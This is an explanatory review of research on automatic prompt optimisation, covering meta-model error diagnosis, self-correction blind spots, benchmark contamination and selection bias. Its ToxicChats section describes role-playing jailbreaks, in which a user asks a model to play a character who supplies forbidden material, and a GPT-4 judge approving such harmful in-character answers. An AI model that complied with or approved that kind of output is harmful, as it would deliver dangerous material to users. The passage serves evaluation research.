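GPT-4 missed one of its own errors when it served as both the task model and the meta-model in PROMPTED, a system that rewrites the prompt for each test input. The task was to join the last letters of "Ulises Derek Adrianna Eugene", which gives "skae". The task model answered "skeene". The meta-model listed the four letters correctly, but labelled "skeene" correct and left the prompt unchanged. On this kind of question, PROMPTED scored 58.2%, while GPT-4 scored 90.4% when told to think step by step. Wrong answers that the meta-model accepted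 made up 18% of the rewriting errors that Srivastava and colleagues classified.

### Role-playing attacks

PROMPTED doesn't give its meta-model the correct answer for the test input, so the loop ends if the meta-model mistakenly judges an output correct. This mattered most on ToxicChats, a set of chatbot requests that includes many disguised harmful ones. In a role-playing attack, the user asks the model to play a character who would supply the forbidden material. When GPT-4 was the meta-model, it sometimes approved the harmful answer because the task model had stayed in character.

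| Task model | No rewriting | Meta-model and resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24 | GPT-4: 80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18 | Mixtral: 88; Mistral: 86 |
| Mixtral | 24 | Mixtral: 92; Mistral: 78 |

*ToxicChats scores (%) that Srivastava and colleagues report, from manual marking of 50 requests.*

Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, open-weight models from Mistral AI, recognised role-playing attacks better than the GPT models did. GPT-3.5, the weaker model, also did better than GPT-4 as the meta-model for GPT-4, but it did slightly worse on competition maths because it misjudged complicated solutions. So replacing the meta-model changed which errors went undetected, and a stronger model was not always better at catching them.

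These results show a blind spot in GPT-4, but they don't show that sharing one model causes trouble. The highest score in the table belongs to a self-referential setup, Mixtral with Mixtral. By the third-writer formula, the pairing effect for Mixtral writing for itself is 92 − 78 − 88 + 86 = +12 points, though that is only six requests and little more than one standard error. Nobody tested GPT-4 as the meta-model for Mixtral, which would have shown whether GPT-4 misses role-playing attacks in any model's output or mainly in its own. Differences in caution may also explain part of the pattern, since Srivastava and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as more cautious than GPT-4.

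### What a gold answer leaves open

Most optimisation loops include correct answers for the training examples. If the meta-prompt had contained the correct answer, "skae", GPT-4 could have detected that "skeene" was wrong, but it would still have had to find the reason. The task model might have skipped a name, copied too many letters from another, or taken "last letters" to mean word endings. Each cause calls for a different instruction, and the correct answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

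Fuller feedback leaves the meta-model fewer explanations to choose from. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, the meta-model received the faulty sentence from each note and its correction. It could infer from the pair, for example, that a drug didn't suit the symptoms, whereas with only an "ERROR" label it would have had to guess what was wrong.

Guessing seems to have been common in early systems. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 revise prompts for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat. In one experiment with Llama, they replaced the real failures with fake ones, made by flipping the task model's answers. If GPT-4 had been learning from the failures, the fake ones should have ruined the search. Instead, results were comparable on three of four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth.

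GPT-4's feedback was also much the same in both conditions. On a counting task, it often wrote that the task model might not count "a" or "an" as one, even when the prompt already addressed this. From the second step on, more than half of the feedback on a prompt repeated earlier feedback. Ma and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 may have been making educated guesses based on prior knowledge of the task. They did not rule out that some diagnoses were right but the rewriting failed. Some revisions did contain useful ideas, which further rewording brought out.

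GPT-4 wasn't diagnosing itself in any of this. So a useless diagnosis from a model examining its own errors is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because a different model may do no better.

### How often models catch their own mistakes

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured self-correction by placing the same error in two positions. In one condition the error appears in the model's own unfinished reply, and in the other it appears in the user's message. The blind spot is the share of the model's correcting ability that disappears in its own reply:

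$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of errors in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so these models could often correct the error but didn't do so without this cue.

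That figure doesn't carry over directly to prompt optimisation, where the meta-model receives the failed answers as text in a new request. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues that reviewing work in a fresh session removes the trigger for the blind spot, because the model no longer treats the text as its own. But the benefit may be small. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared review in a fresh session with review in the original session, using documents and code with planted errors. The F1 scores were 28.6% and 27.1% respectively, and the difference was not significant.

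A second measurement by Tsui is closer to a failure log without gold answers. It used errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the models were shown these errors as someone else's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, and choosing errors that a model has already missed makes the test hard. Still, a new context clearly doesn't make a model an independent reviewer.

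How much it helps to bring in another model depends on the task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, asking each to label answers correct or incorrect without a key. They measured the gain from keeping only the answers that the checker accepts:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{right})$$

If 60% of all answers are right and 70% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain from checking is 10 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model of another family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's. Reasoning training strengthened this pattern, possibly because models trained this way already check their work while solving. Qwen3 did so in 96% of its outputs.

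Maths and logic puzzles gave larger gains than factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Diagnosing errors probably follows the same pattern. A model given the correct answer to a sum can recompute each line to find its mistake, but it can only restate the correct answer to a question about a drug interaction it has never learnt.

### The case for self-knowledge

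Sharing weights could also be an advantage, because a model might have information about its own habits that an outsider has to guess. This is the idea behind Gu's "model empathy". *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether a model's account of its own mistakes helps to improve its prompt.

The task model rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and human ratings were treated as the correct answers. It started with a deliberately muddled rubric. In each of five rounds, the task model rated ten responses, and then the meta-model, Claude Opus 4.6, revised the rubric. In the outcome-only condition, Opus saw the examples with both the model's ratings and the human ratings. In the self-report condition, the task model studied those results and described how it had made its decisions and where it had gone wrong.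 Opus then worked from that description. Finally, the researchers had the task model rate 75 new responses with the final rubric and measured the squared error.

For every model without special training, self-reports led to worse rubrics than outcomes did. This held even for Claude Opus 4.5, a close relative of the meta-model, so weak task models can't be the whole explanation. The self-reports attributed errors to conflicts in the rubric that were not causing them, and Opus 4.6 then fixed the wrong problem. The task models made these misdiagnoses even though they had been given the gold ratings.

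The comparison is a little unfair to self-reports, because a summary of ten examples contains less information than the examples. A fairer comparison would give Opus the examples both times, once with the task model's diagnosis and once with an outsider's.

Zeng and colleagues also trained three open models to predict their own behaviour. In each family, the best of 13 trained variants did better with self-reports than with outcomes, but they chose the best variant by the size of its advantage for self-reports. Picking the largest of 13 noisy differences biases the result towards self-reports. The average over all 13 variants of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, is stronger evidence, and it also favoured self-reports.

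Their worked example, one run on verbosity, shows how such an advantage can arise. The trained GPT-OSS had an error of 0.613 with self-reports and 2.800 with outcomes, while the untrained one had errors of 0.813 and 0.427. The untrained model with plain outcomes produced the best of the four rubrics. The trained model did better with self-reports than with outcomes mostly because its error with outcomes was so large.

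Models also didn't reliably predict their own behavior better than other models could. After training, Qwen3-8B was better than Llama-3.1-8B at predicting how often a prompt edit would change Llama's answers. The researchers did find an advantage for self-prediction when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS. A predictor's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it shares weights with the model it is predicting.

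A translation study is more favourable to using one model. In *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, Ki and Carpuat (2025) had three language models simplify English sentences before Tower-Instruct, a model trained for translation, translated them. The models rewrote the input instead of the instructions and were not shown any failures. Tower-Instruct's own simplifications gave the best overall quality. They raised the score for translation into German from 0.898 to 0.907 on xCOMET, an automatic measure that uses the source, the translation and a human reference. LLaMA-3's simplifications were easier to translate but lost more of the meaning.

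Ki and Carpuat attribute Tower-Instruct's success to its translation training and its familiarity with this kind of test material, both of which another translation model could share. They also found that asking models to make the text easy to translate worked less well than asking them to simplify it. This also counts against self-knowledge, because if Tower-Instruct had known which sentences it handles well, it should have used that knowledge when asked to make the text easy to translate.

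### An outsider may have the same blind spot

Replacing the meta-model with an unrelated one is only a partial control, because unrelated models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were more accurate. On one leaderboard, it was about 60%, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options.

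The overlap can be larger still in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Two models that agree on a diagnosis may therefore both be wrong. A good outside model is one whose errors differ measurably from the task model's, regardless of which company made it.

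Asking the same meta-model for several diagnoses is no substitute. *ESPO* (2026) describes an optimiser that uses several strategies to diversify its revisions, but runs them all on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper acknowledges that the candidate prompts remain correlated because they share that model, and it did not try mixing models.

In Song's review experiment, pairing Claude with a different model caught more errors than using Claude twice, but the reason is unclear. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 30 documents and programs under review, which contained 150 planted errors. Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly on F1, but both found only 41% of the errors that either found. One review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from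 GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Because the errors were planted, the experiment does not measure how well Claude notices its own mistakes. Song also could not verify the original Claude outputs, so the exact figures are less certain.

### One failure log, two writers

One direct test for a shared blind spot is to give the same failure log to the task model and to an unrelated model of similar ability, then compare which types of error their revisions fix. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) offers a precedent for counting fixes by type. On HotpotQA, diagnoses such as "wrong span of text" tended to precede large gains, while persistent maths errors often needed several revisions. The paper used only one optimiser, so this test would need to add a second model to write revisions.

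1. The evaluator runs the task model several times under the seed prompt and keeps the questions that it consistently gets wrong. Otherwise lucky answers will later look like repairs.
2. A person sorts the failures by type before either model writes anything. If the task model did the sorting, its blind spot could distort the categories.
3. The evaluator divides each type into a log for the writers and a set of unseen failures for scoring.
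4. Both models receive the same log and meta-prompt, with gold answers and without the name of the model that failed. Each writes at least five revisions in separate sessions.
5. The task model answers the unseen failures under every revision, along with questions that it used to get right, since a revision can also break things.

Suppose the unseen set holds 40 failures from missed negations and 40 from arithmetic slips. The task model's own revisions repair an average of 8 negation failures and 22 arithmetic failures, and the outsider's repair 24 and 21. The 40-point gap on negations has a standard error of about 10 points from the choice of questions, and the spread across the five revisions shows how much uncertainty the writing adds. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, with a large gap on negations and almost none on arithmetic. If the outsider had done better on both types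 by a similar amount, the simpler explanation would have been that it writes better prompts.

The outsider might just be better at negation. Reversing the roles checks this. Both models revise a prompt based on the outsider's failures, and the outsider then does the task. If the first model repairs missed negations in the outsider's log but not in its own, it has trouble specifically with its own errors. If it fails on both logs, it is weak at negation in general, and using the same model in both roles matters only because that weakness appears in both.

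When neither writer repairs a type of error, both may have missed the cause, or no prompt may be able to fix it. The evaluator can add a human-written explanation of the cause to the meta-prompt and repeat steps 4 and 5. If the new prompts repair the errors, the writers had missed the cause. If they don't, a person can write the instruction directly to test whether the task model can follow it.

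## Finding benchmark knowledge that the meta-model adds

Some of the advice in a winning prompt may not come from the failure log. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini that includes the line "You are the final answerer for HotpotQA." The prompt asks for the shortest name that answers the question, for example "Newcastle United" rather than "Newcastle United F.C." HotpotQA's scorer accepts only an answer that matches the reference, so this rule can be worth many points. GPT-5 could have inferred the rule from wrong answers in the log, or it could have learned it in training, because HotpotQA has been public since 2018. If it learned the rule in training, the score would rise even though the meta-model had learned nothing from the optimisation data.

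That isn't necessarily cheating. GPT-5's prompt for LiveBench-Math includes the rule that a sample variance divides by $n-1$, which is general knowledge and helps with statistics problems in general. The short-name rule reflects familiarity with HotpotQA's format, so it also helps on new HotpotQA questions, but not in an application that requires full names. A memorised test item helps only on the test. Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes training on another random split of the same benchmark, even if the model never saw a test item.

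Knowledge can pass from one model to another through a prompt. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *K2P*. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model solved practice questions without an answer key and turned its solutions into general instructions for a smaller model. It then revised them after comparing the smaller model's answers with its own. The instructions raised average accuracy in seven of eight combinations of task and small model.

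### Withholding the failure log

Dumitrescu and colleagues tested how much ReAPO, their agent-based optimiser, depends on its diagnostic tools. GPT-4.1 Mini did the task throughout, and either GPT-4.1 Mini or GPT-5 wrote the prompts. With full feedback, the meta-model could read the questions and the task model's transcripts. In a middle condition, it got each example's score and the evaluator's comments on failures, but not the questions or transcripts. In the score-only condition, it got only the overall training score each round, though it could still read the current prompts and inspect how the system was built.

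| Benchmark | Seed prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini: full | GPT-4.1 Mini: comments | GPT-4.1 Mini: score only | GPT-5: full | GPT-5: comments | GPT-5: score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.3 | 68.5 | 36.1 | 39.3 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| HoVer | 43.9 | 54.3 | 52.6 | 51.9 | 59.1 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| LiveBench-Math | 59.0 | 61.6 | 59.1 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| IFBench | 48.4 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 51.0 |

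*Test scores (%) of GPT-4.1 Mini, by meta-model and type of feedback.*

When the model writing the prompts saw only scores, the HotpotQA result fell from 68.5% to 39.3% with GPT-4.1 Mini's prompts, but only from 68.2% to 66.8% with GPT-5's. GPT-5 kept 27.5 of its 28.9 points of gain without seeing any questions. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 put what it already knew about the task into the prompts.

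The 39.3% is the seed prompt's score, because GPT-4.1 Mini ended up keeping the seed. The first attempt didn't get that far, because ReAPO's instructions still mentioned the missing tools and GPT-4.1 Mini kept calling them until the researchers deleted the references.

The contrast between the two meta-models is much weaker on the other benchmarks. Without the diagnostics, GPT-4.1 Mini's scores fell by 2.4 points on HoVer, 2.6 on LiveBench-Math and 0.2 on IFBench, while GPT-5's fell by 0.6, 2.0 and 1.0. Differences this small could be luck in the search. GPT-5's HoVer prompt scored 2.8 points lower in the comments condition than in the score-only one, even though GPT-5 had more information in the comments condition. So on public benchmarks, the case for prior knowledge rests mostly on HotpotQA.

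The researchers then repeated the comparison on their company's agent tasks, with GPT-5 as the meta-model.

| Task | Seed prompt | Full feedback | Score only | Cost of losing diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Management (booking meetings) | 51.4 | 71.1 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Claim History (advice on insurance appeals) | 66.6 | 97.8 | 90.2 | 7.6 |
| Customer Support Triage (routing requests) | 79.8 | 76.3 | 72.3 | 4.0 |
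| SQL (answering questions from a database) | 70.7 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 0.6 |

*Test scores (%) of GPT-4.1 Mini under GPT-5's prompts on company tasks.*

On a fifth task, Product Questions, the loss was also under one point. Dumitrescu and colleagues note that SQL and product questions are common tasks, probably well represented in GPT-5's training data. The SQL task is hardly private, because the table names and a customer's email address in its prompts match Chinook, a sample database used in many tutorials.

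Meeting Management, by contrast, has rules of its own that nobody could guess. In a related run, where GPT-5 also did the task, the full-feedback prompt sets the default start time to noon and the default length to 30 minutes. It also prescribes the wording of the agent's reports, including the ungrammatical phrase "Meeting collision for between". A meta-model can learn that phrase from the reference outputs, but not from general knowledge of calendars.

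*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models optimised low-level code. Repeated feedback made results worse where the model had little prior knowledge. For less common input shapes, a conventional search tool beat the language-model agent on about 70% of the programs.

### Prior knowledge or greater ability

GPT-5 is also more capable than GPT-4.1 Mini, which could explain much of the HotpotQA result. A capable model might write a decent prompt for an unfamiliar task from a short description and learn more from five rounds of scores. GPT-4.1 Mini's endless calls to missing tools seem to come from limited ability rather than unfamiliarity with HotpotQA.

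The company tasks don't settle the question either, because familiarity isn't the only difference between them and the public tasks. Their agents work over several turns and call tools, so a revision written without diagnostics can break something in more ways.

That may be part of what happened in Meeting Management. ReAPO returns the prompt with the highest training score, and the seed prompt is one of the candidates, so the score-only prompt must have done at least as well as the seed in training. Yet it scored 15.3 points lower than the seed on the test. Only 19.7 of the 35 points are therefore improvement over the seed that GPT-5 failed to find without diagnostics, and the rest is the score-only prompt's drop below the seed on new requests.

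Two more results fit poorly with a simple division into familiar public tasks and unfamiliar private ones:

- PUPA is a public benchmark, but GPT-5 needed detailed feedback there. In a side experiment, the meta-models got the overall score without the separate judgements of answer quality and privacy, though they could still read the outputs. GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 91.4% to 84.2% and GPT-5's from 93.1% to 85.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.3% with the same reduced feedback, which Dumitrescu and colleagues attribute to its greater capability.
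- Claim History is a proprietary workflow, but GPT-5 achieved 23.6 of its 31.2 points of gain from scores alone. The unoptimised agent often got the output format wrong, and a capable model can fix that without knowing anything about the company.

Prior knowledge remains a plausible explanation for HotpotQA. But GPT-5's prompt had no advantage there when both meta-models had full feedback, so GPT-4.1 Mini could apparently learn something from the log that was as useful as whatever GPT-5 already knew. A score-only run therefore shows how much of a gain is available without the log, but not how much of the gain in the full run came from memory.

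### Outside knowledge and the model's own memory

*Beyond Elicitation* (2025) distinguishes prompts that draw out abilities a model already has from prompts that supply outside knowledge, and puts ordinary prompt optimisation in the first group. That is strictly true only if the meta-model has no knowledge that the task model lacks. When GPT-5 writes a prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompt can also supply outside knowledge.

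Sharing one model is the cleaner control because it keeps other models' knowledge out of the prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the gain comes from the data. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every role. When they asked it to improve the seed prompt without any examples, scores rose significantly on graduate-level science questions and multi-step arithmetic, but not on logic puzzles. Putting wrong answers in the feedback caused no significant loss on any of the three, although the tests could have missed small effects. Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers within the length limit. Feedback still helped on some tasks, most clearly on arithmetic.

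General advice of that kind is legitimate, but a prompt can draw out memorised answers in the same way. Suppose a task model has memorised the answers to 40% of the test questions, and under the seed prompt it gets half of those questions and half of the rest right. A new prompt leads it to recall every memorised answer but doesn't improve its answers to the other questions. The score rises from 50% to 70%, but a user with new questions gains nothing. This can happen as easily with one model in both roles as with two.

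Memorisation can also make a real improvement look smaller. If the model has memorised 40% of the answers and already gives all of them with the seed prompt, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% on the remaining questions moves the total only from 70% to 76%.

### How exposed public benchmarks are

The 40% in that example is plausible. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four open base models (models not further trained as assistants) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced its complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which was in the input.

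Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval (programming problems), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (expert science questions). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0.8% and none. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because a model can often solve a problem it has also memorised. It cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2 to 17.2, which can't be a fair estimate of its arithmetic.

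The study did not cover HotpotQA or any GPT model, so it doesn't show what GPT-5 had memorised. A leak rate of zero also doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test items. Proprietary models have seen test items too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the benchmark's software repair tasks.

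Reciting test items is different from writing them into a prompt. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has done something closer to the latter. Qin and colleagues asked it to list the instructions it had received for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents. On 34 of them, an automatic judge found that Kimi's list included rules that appeared only in the benchmark's hidden tests. Kimi's predecessor listed such rules on 6 tasks. One task asked for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach, and Kimi listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. As a meta-model, Kimi could put such rules into a prompt, where they would look like sensible advice.

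### Controls

The easiest control to run is a no-feedback arm. The meta-model gets the seed prompt and a task description, and writes several prompts without seeing examples or scores. The evaluator tests all of them and reports the average, since picking the best would mean using the scores to choose a prompt. *HapBO* (2026) used a similar check for a system in which a language model helps tune numerical settings. On one public benchmark, the model's blind guesses achieved 48–68% of the possible improvement. When the researchers named a standard mathematical test function, the model gave its exact optimum.

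That last result is a good reason to hide the benchmark's name. GPT-5's prompts for ReAPO mention HotpotQA, HoVer and AIME by name, so the optimiser could evidently identify the benchmarks. Removing the name from file names and descriptions is easy, though a model may still recognise the benchmark from its format.

A score-only arm is less strict than the no-feedback arm, because the meta-model can learn by trial and error. Comparing the two shows how much the scores contribute.

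An evaluator can separate a meta-model's knowledge of a benchmark from its ability to learn from feedback by changing one of the benchmark's conventions while keeping the difficulty about the same. For example, HotpotQA's answer key could require full official names instead of short ones. A meta-model that relies on memory would tend to write the old short-name rule, while one that learns from feedback should drop it. Kimi K3.1 failed a test of this kind in an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker that Qin and colleagues describe. It kept following a remembered rule after the task file had changed to contradict it.

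Private tasks protect against memorised items and familiar formats, if they really are private. Items written after the model's training protect only against memorised items, since the short-name rule still helps on new HotpotQA-style questions. These items must be written after both the task model and the meta-model were trained, which is easier to check when the two are the same. A developer's assurance that it removed the test questions from the training data is weaker protection because, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic examples can remain and still point to the answers.

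The no-feedback arm is most informative when both the task model and an outside model write prompts for it. Suppose the seed prompt scores 50%, the task model's prompts average 56% and the outside model's average 64%. The eight-point gap between the models can't come from the optimisation data, but it could reflect either knowledge of the benchmark or better writing. If the gap shrinks to two points on a private task of similar difficulty, most of it probably depended on familiarity with the benchmark. If it stays at eight, the outside model more likely writes better prompts.

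## Keeping the optimisation data apart from the test

Even on a private benchmark that no model has memorised, a score can come out too high if information about the test reaches the prompt during the experiment. The standard protection is the three-way split introduced earlier, into a feedback (or training) set, a selection (or validation) set and a test set. A sound run goes like this:

1. The researchers group related examples, such as several questions about one document, and put each group into a single set.
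2. They write down the seed prompt, the optimiser's settings, the budget, the measure of success and the rule for choosing a winner.
3. The meta-model sees questions, outputs and correct answers from the feedback set only.
4. The program scores the candidates on the selection set, applies the rule and freezes the winning prompt.
5. The task model answers the test questions under the seed prompt and under the winner, with the same settings.
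6. The researchers report the difference. If they revise the prompt afterwards, they need new test questions for the next claim.

According to Li and Long (2026) in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, each choice that depends on a set of examples makes scores on that set less trustworthy, and the effect grows with the number of options. Scores on a set that no stage of the search has read need no correction.

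The selection set can't double as the test, even though the meta-model never sees its questions. Picking the highest score favours prompts that scored well by luck as well as good ones.

### How luck inflates the winner's score

Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the selection set has 50 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/50}$, or 6.5 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Selection bias should therefore inflate the best score by about 12 points, to 82%. On new questions, the winning prompt will score about 70%, like the other 19.

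Real candidates answer the same questions, so their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, part of each score's error is common to all the prompts and can't affect which one wins. Only the rest produces selection bias:

$$\text{expected bias} \approx m_k \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

Here $a$ is the true accuracy, $n$ is the number of questions and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws (1.87 for 20 prompts). With a correlation of 0.6, the bias in the example falls from 12 points to about 7.7. Using four times as many questions would halve the bias. Doubling the number of prompts to 40 would raise $m_k$ only to 2.16, so a small selection set adds more bias than a long search.

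The bias shrinks further when prompts differ in quality, because luck is then less likely to decide which one scores best. Li and Long measured this on Banking77, a set of customer queries to sort into 77 categories. They compared 64 prompt recipes that combined different instructions and ways of choosing worked examples. When they picked the best recipe on 64 queries, its score was on average 2.3 points too high with one task model and 2.8 with another. In the worst 5% of draws, it was more than 7 points too high.

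In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on maths and law questions. When they scored all the shortlisted prompts on one set and reported the highest score, it averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the optimiser, and I would not attribute all of that gap to luck.

The reference is a nearly equally weighted average over the shortlist, so part of the gap is the real difference between the best prompt and an average one. Another of the paper's methods picks the winner on half the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over ten random splits. The single-set winner's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that average, and this difference is a better estimate of how much luck raised the winner's score. Repeated splitting is also reasonable when there are too few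 examples for three large sets.

Early prompt optimisation often used no selection set. In the OPRO experiments, Yang and colleagues used training accuracy both to guide the search and to rank its results. Training accuracy was often 5–20% higher than test accuracy. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, they trained on at most 50 examples per task, and a default run of 200 steps produced 1,600 prompts. If those prompts were all equally good, with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6 between their scores, the formula gives a bias of about 14 points, so selection alone could explain a gap of that size.

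### Comparing a gain with what chance would give

An evaluator can estimate the selection bias from the scores of an actual search, and *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* describes one way. The researchers took the difference between the winner's and the seed's scores on each question and shifted these differences so that they averaged zero. They then flipped the signs at random to create imaginary prompts with no real advantage. They created as many of these as the search had tried, kept the best one, and repeated the process 20,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 was the meta-model and DeepSeek V4 Flash the task model.

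| Optimiser and benchmark | Prompts compared | Gain on selection data | Chance gain: median (95th percentile) | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 (4.6) | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 (9.1) | −6.2 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 (competition maths) | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 (4.9) | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 (9.8) | +0.4 |

*Gains in points. The scoring measure differs between rows but is the same within each row.*

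A gain of 6.0 points was convincing for the best of three prompts but unremarkable for the best of 20. Only the gain above the 95th percentile clearly carried over to the test. The 6.2-point loss on HotpotQA is too large to be explained only by a lucky gain disappearing. SkillOpt had accepted an edit instructing the model to include qualifying phrases, and the longer answers matched the reference answers less well.

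The largest reversal in the study is harder to interpret. With Qwen3.8-27B as the task model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the HotpotQA selection set but lost 3.2 on the test. However, its selection score started at 62.0%, while the plain seed prompt scored 82.2% on the test. With 100 selection questions and 500 test questions, a 20-point gap is too large to be chance. The selection runs probably differed from the test in more than the choice of questions, so the reversal isn't a clean measurement of overfitting.

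Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, estimated how much the best prompt would gain by chance while keeping the correlations between real candidates. They repeatedly resampled the test questions, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that no prompt was truly better than the seed, and recorded the largest gain that remained. On toxic comment detection, they measured accuracy for whichever identity group had the lowest score. The best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected on average from the best of 36 prompts that were no better than the seed. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 gained 3.8 points against 1.4 by chance, so that gain was probably real.

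These checks help interpret a finished search, but they don't replace a fresh test, particularly when the selection set is very small. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples.

### How much of a validation gain survives

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared validation and test gains across a larger group of runs. Their optimiser, RFDPO, used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks. In each of up to three rounds, GPT-5 received all the questions in a working set, with their correct answers and the task model's wrong outputs. From the second round on, the input also showed which working-set and validation questions had changed from wrong to right, or the reverse, after GPT-5's last revision. RFDPO therefore used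 the validation questions for both feedback and selection, and the test questions for neither.

Seventeen runs returned an edited prompt. Their accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test, about two thirds as much. Most of the difference came from runs on tasks outside MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in academic subjects. The ten MMLU runs gained 2.9 points on validation and 2.6 on the test, while the other seven gained 15.0 and 8.9. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, three got worse on the test, each by one question.

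The average gain was 2.7 points larger on validation than on the test, but this is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because the runs vary so much that the difference has a standard error of about 2.0 points. Choosing the prompt by validation score also doesn't seem to be the main cause of the difference. The nine of the 17 runs that did this gained 8.0 points on validation and 6.7 on the test, while the eight that returned the last prompt gained 7.8 and 3.4. However, those eight all used GPT-4o-mini, so the task model could account for this pattern.

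The risk is clearer in a follow-up on Hearsay, a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify hearsay under US evidence law, broadly an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Mitra and Mahmud ran the search ten more times with GPT-4o-mini, five with the report on what the last revision had changed and five without it. Validation accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points with the report and 2.4 without it, while test accuracy fell by 5.3 and 5.7 points. Someone who looked only at validation accuracy would have concluded that the prompts had improved. All ten runs continued from the same first revision, so their results are not independent.

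### Recoveries, regressions and churn

A small net change can hide many changes in individual answers. Mitra and Mahmud call a question that goes from wrong to right a recovery, and one that goes from right to wrong a regression. The net change is recoveries minus regressions, and churn is their sum.

In the main Hearsay run with GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 replaced a one-line instruction with a six-step legal procedure. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but the number of correct test answers rose only from 35 to 36 out of 49. Seven wrong answers became correct and six correct answers became wrong, for a churn of 13.

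Churn also determines how precisely a test measures the gain. For $R$ recoveries and $G$ regressions among $n$ questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{(R+G) - (R-G)^2/n}}{n}$$

The standard error for Hearsay is 7.4 points, so the 2-point gain could easily have been a loss. If about a quarter of the answers change, as they did on Hearsay, reducing the standard error to 2 points takes roughly 600 questions.

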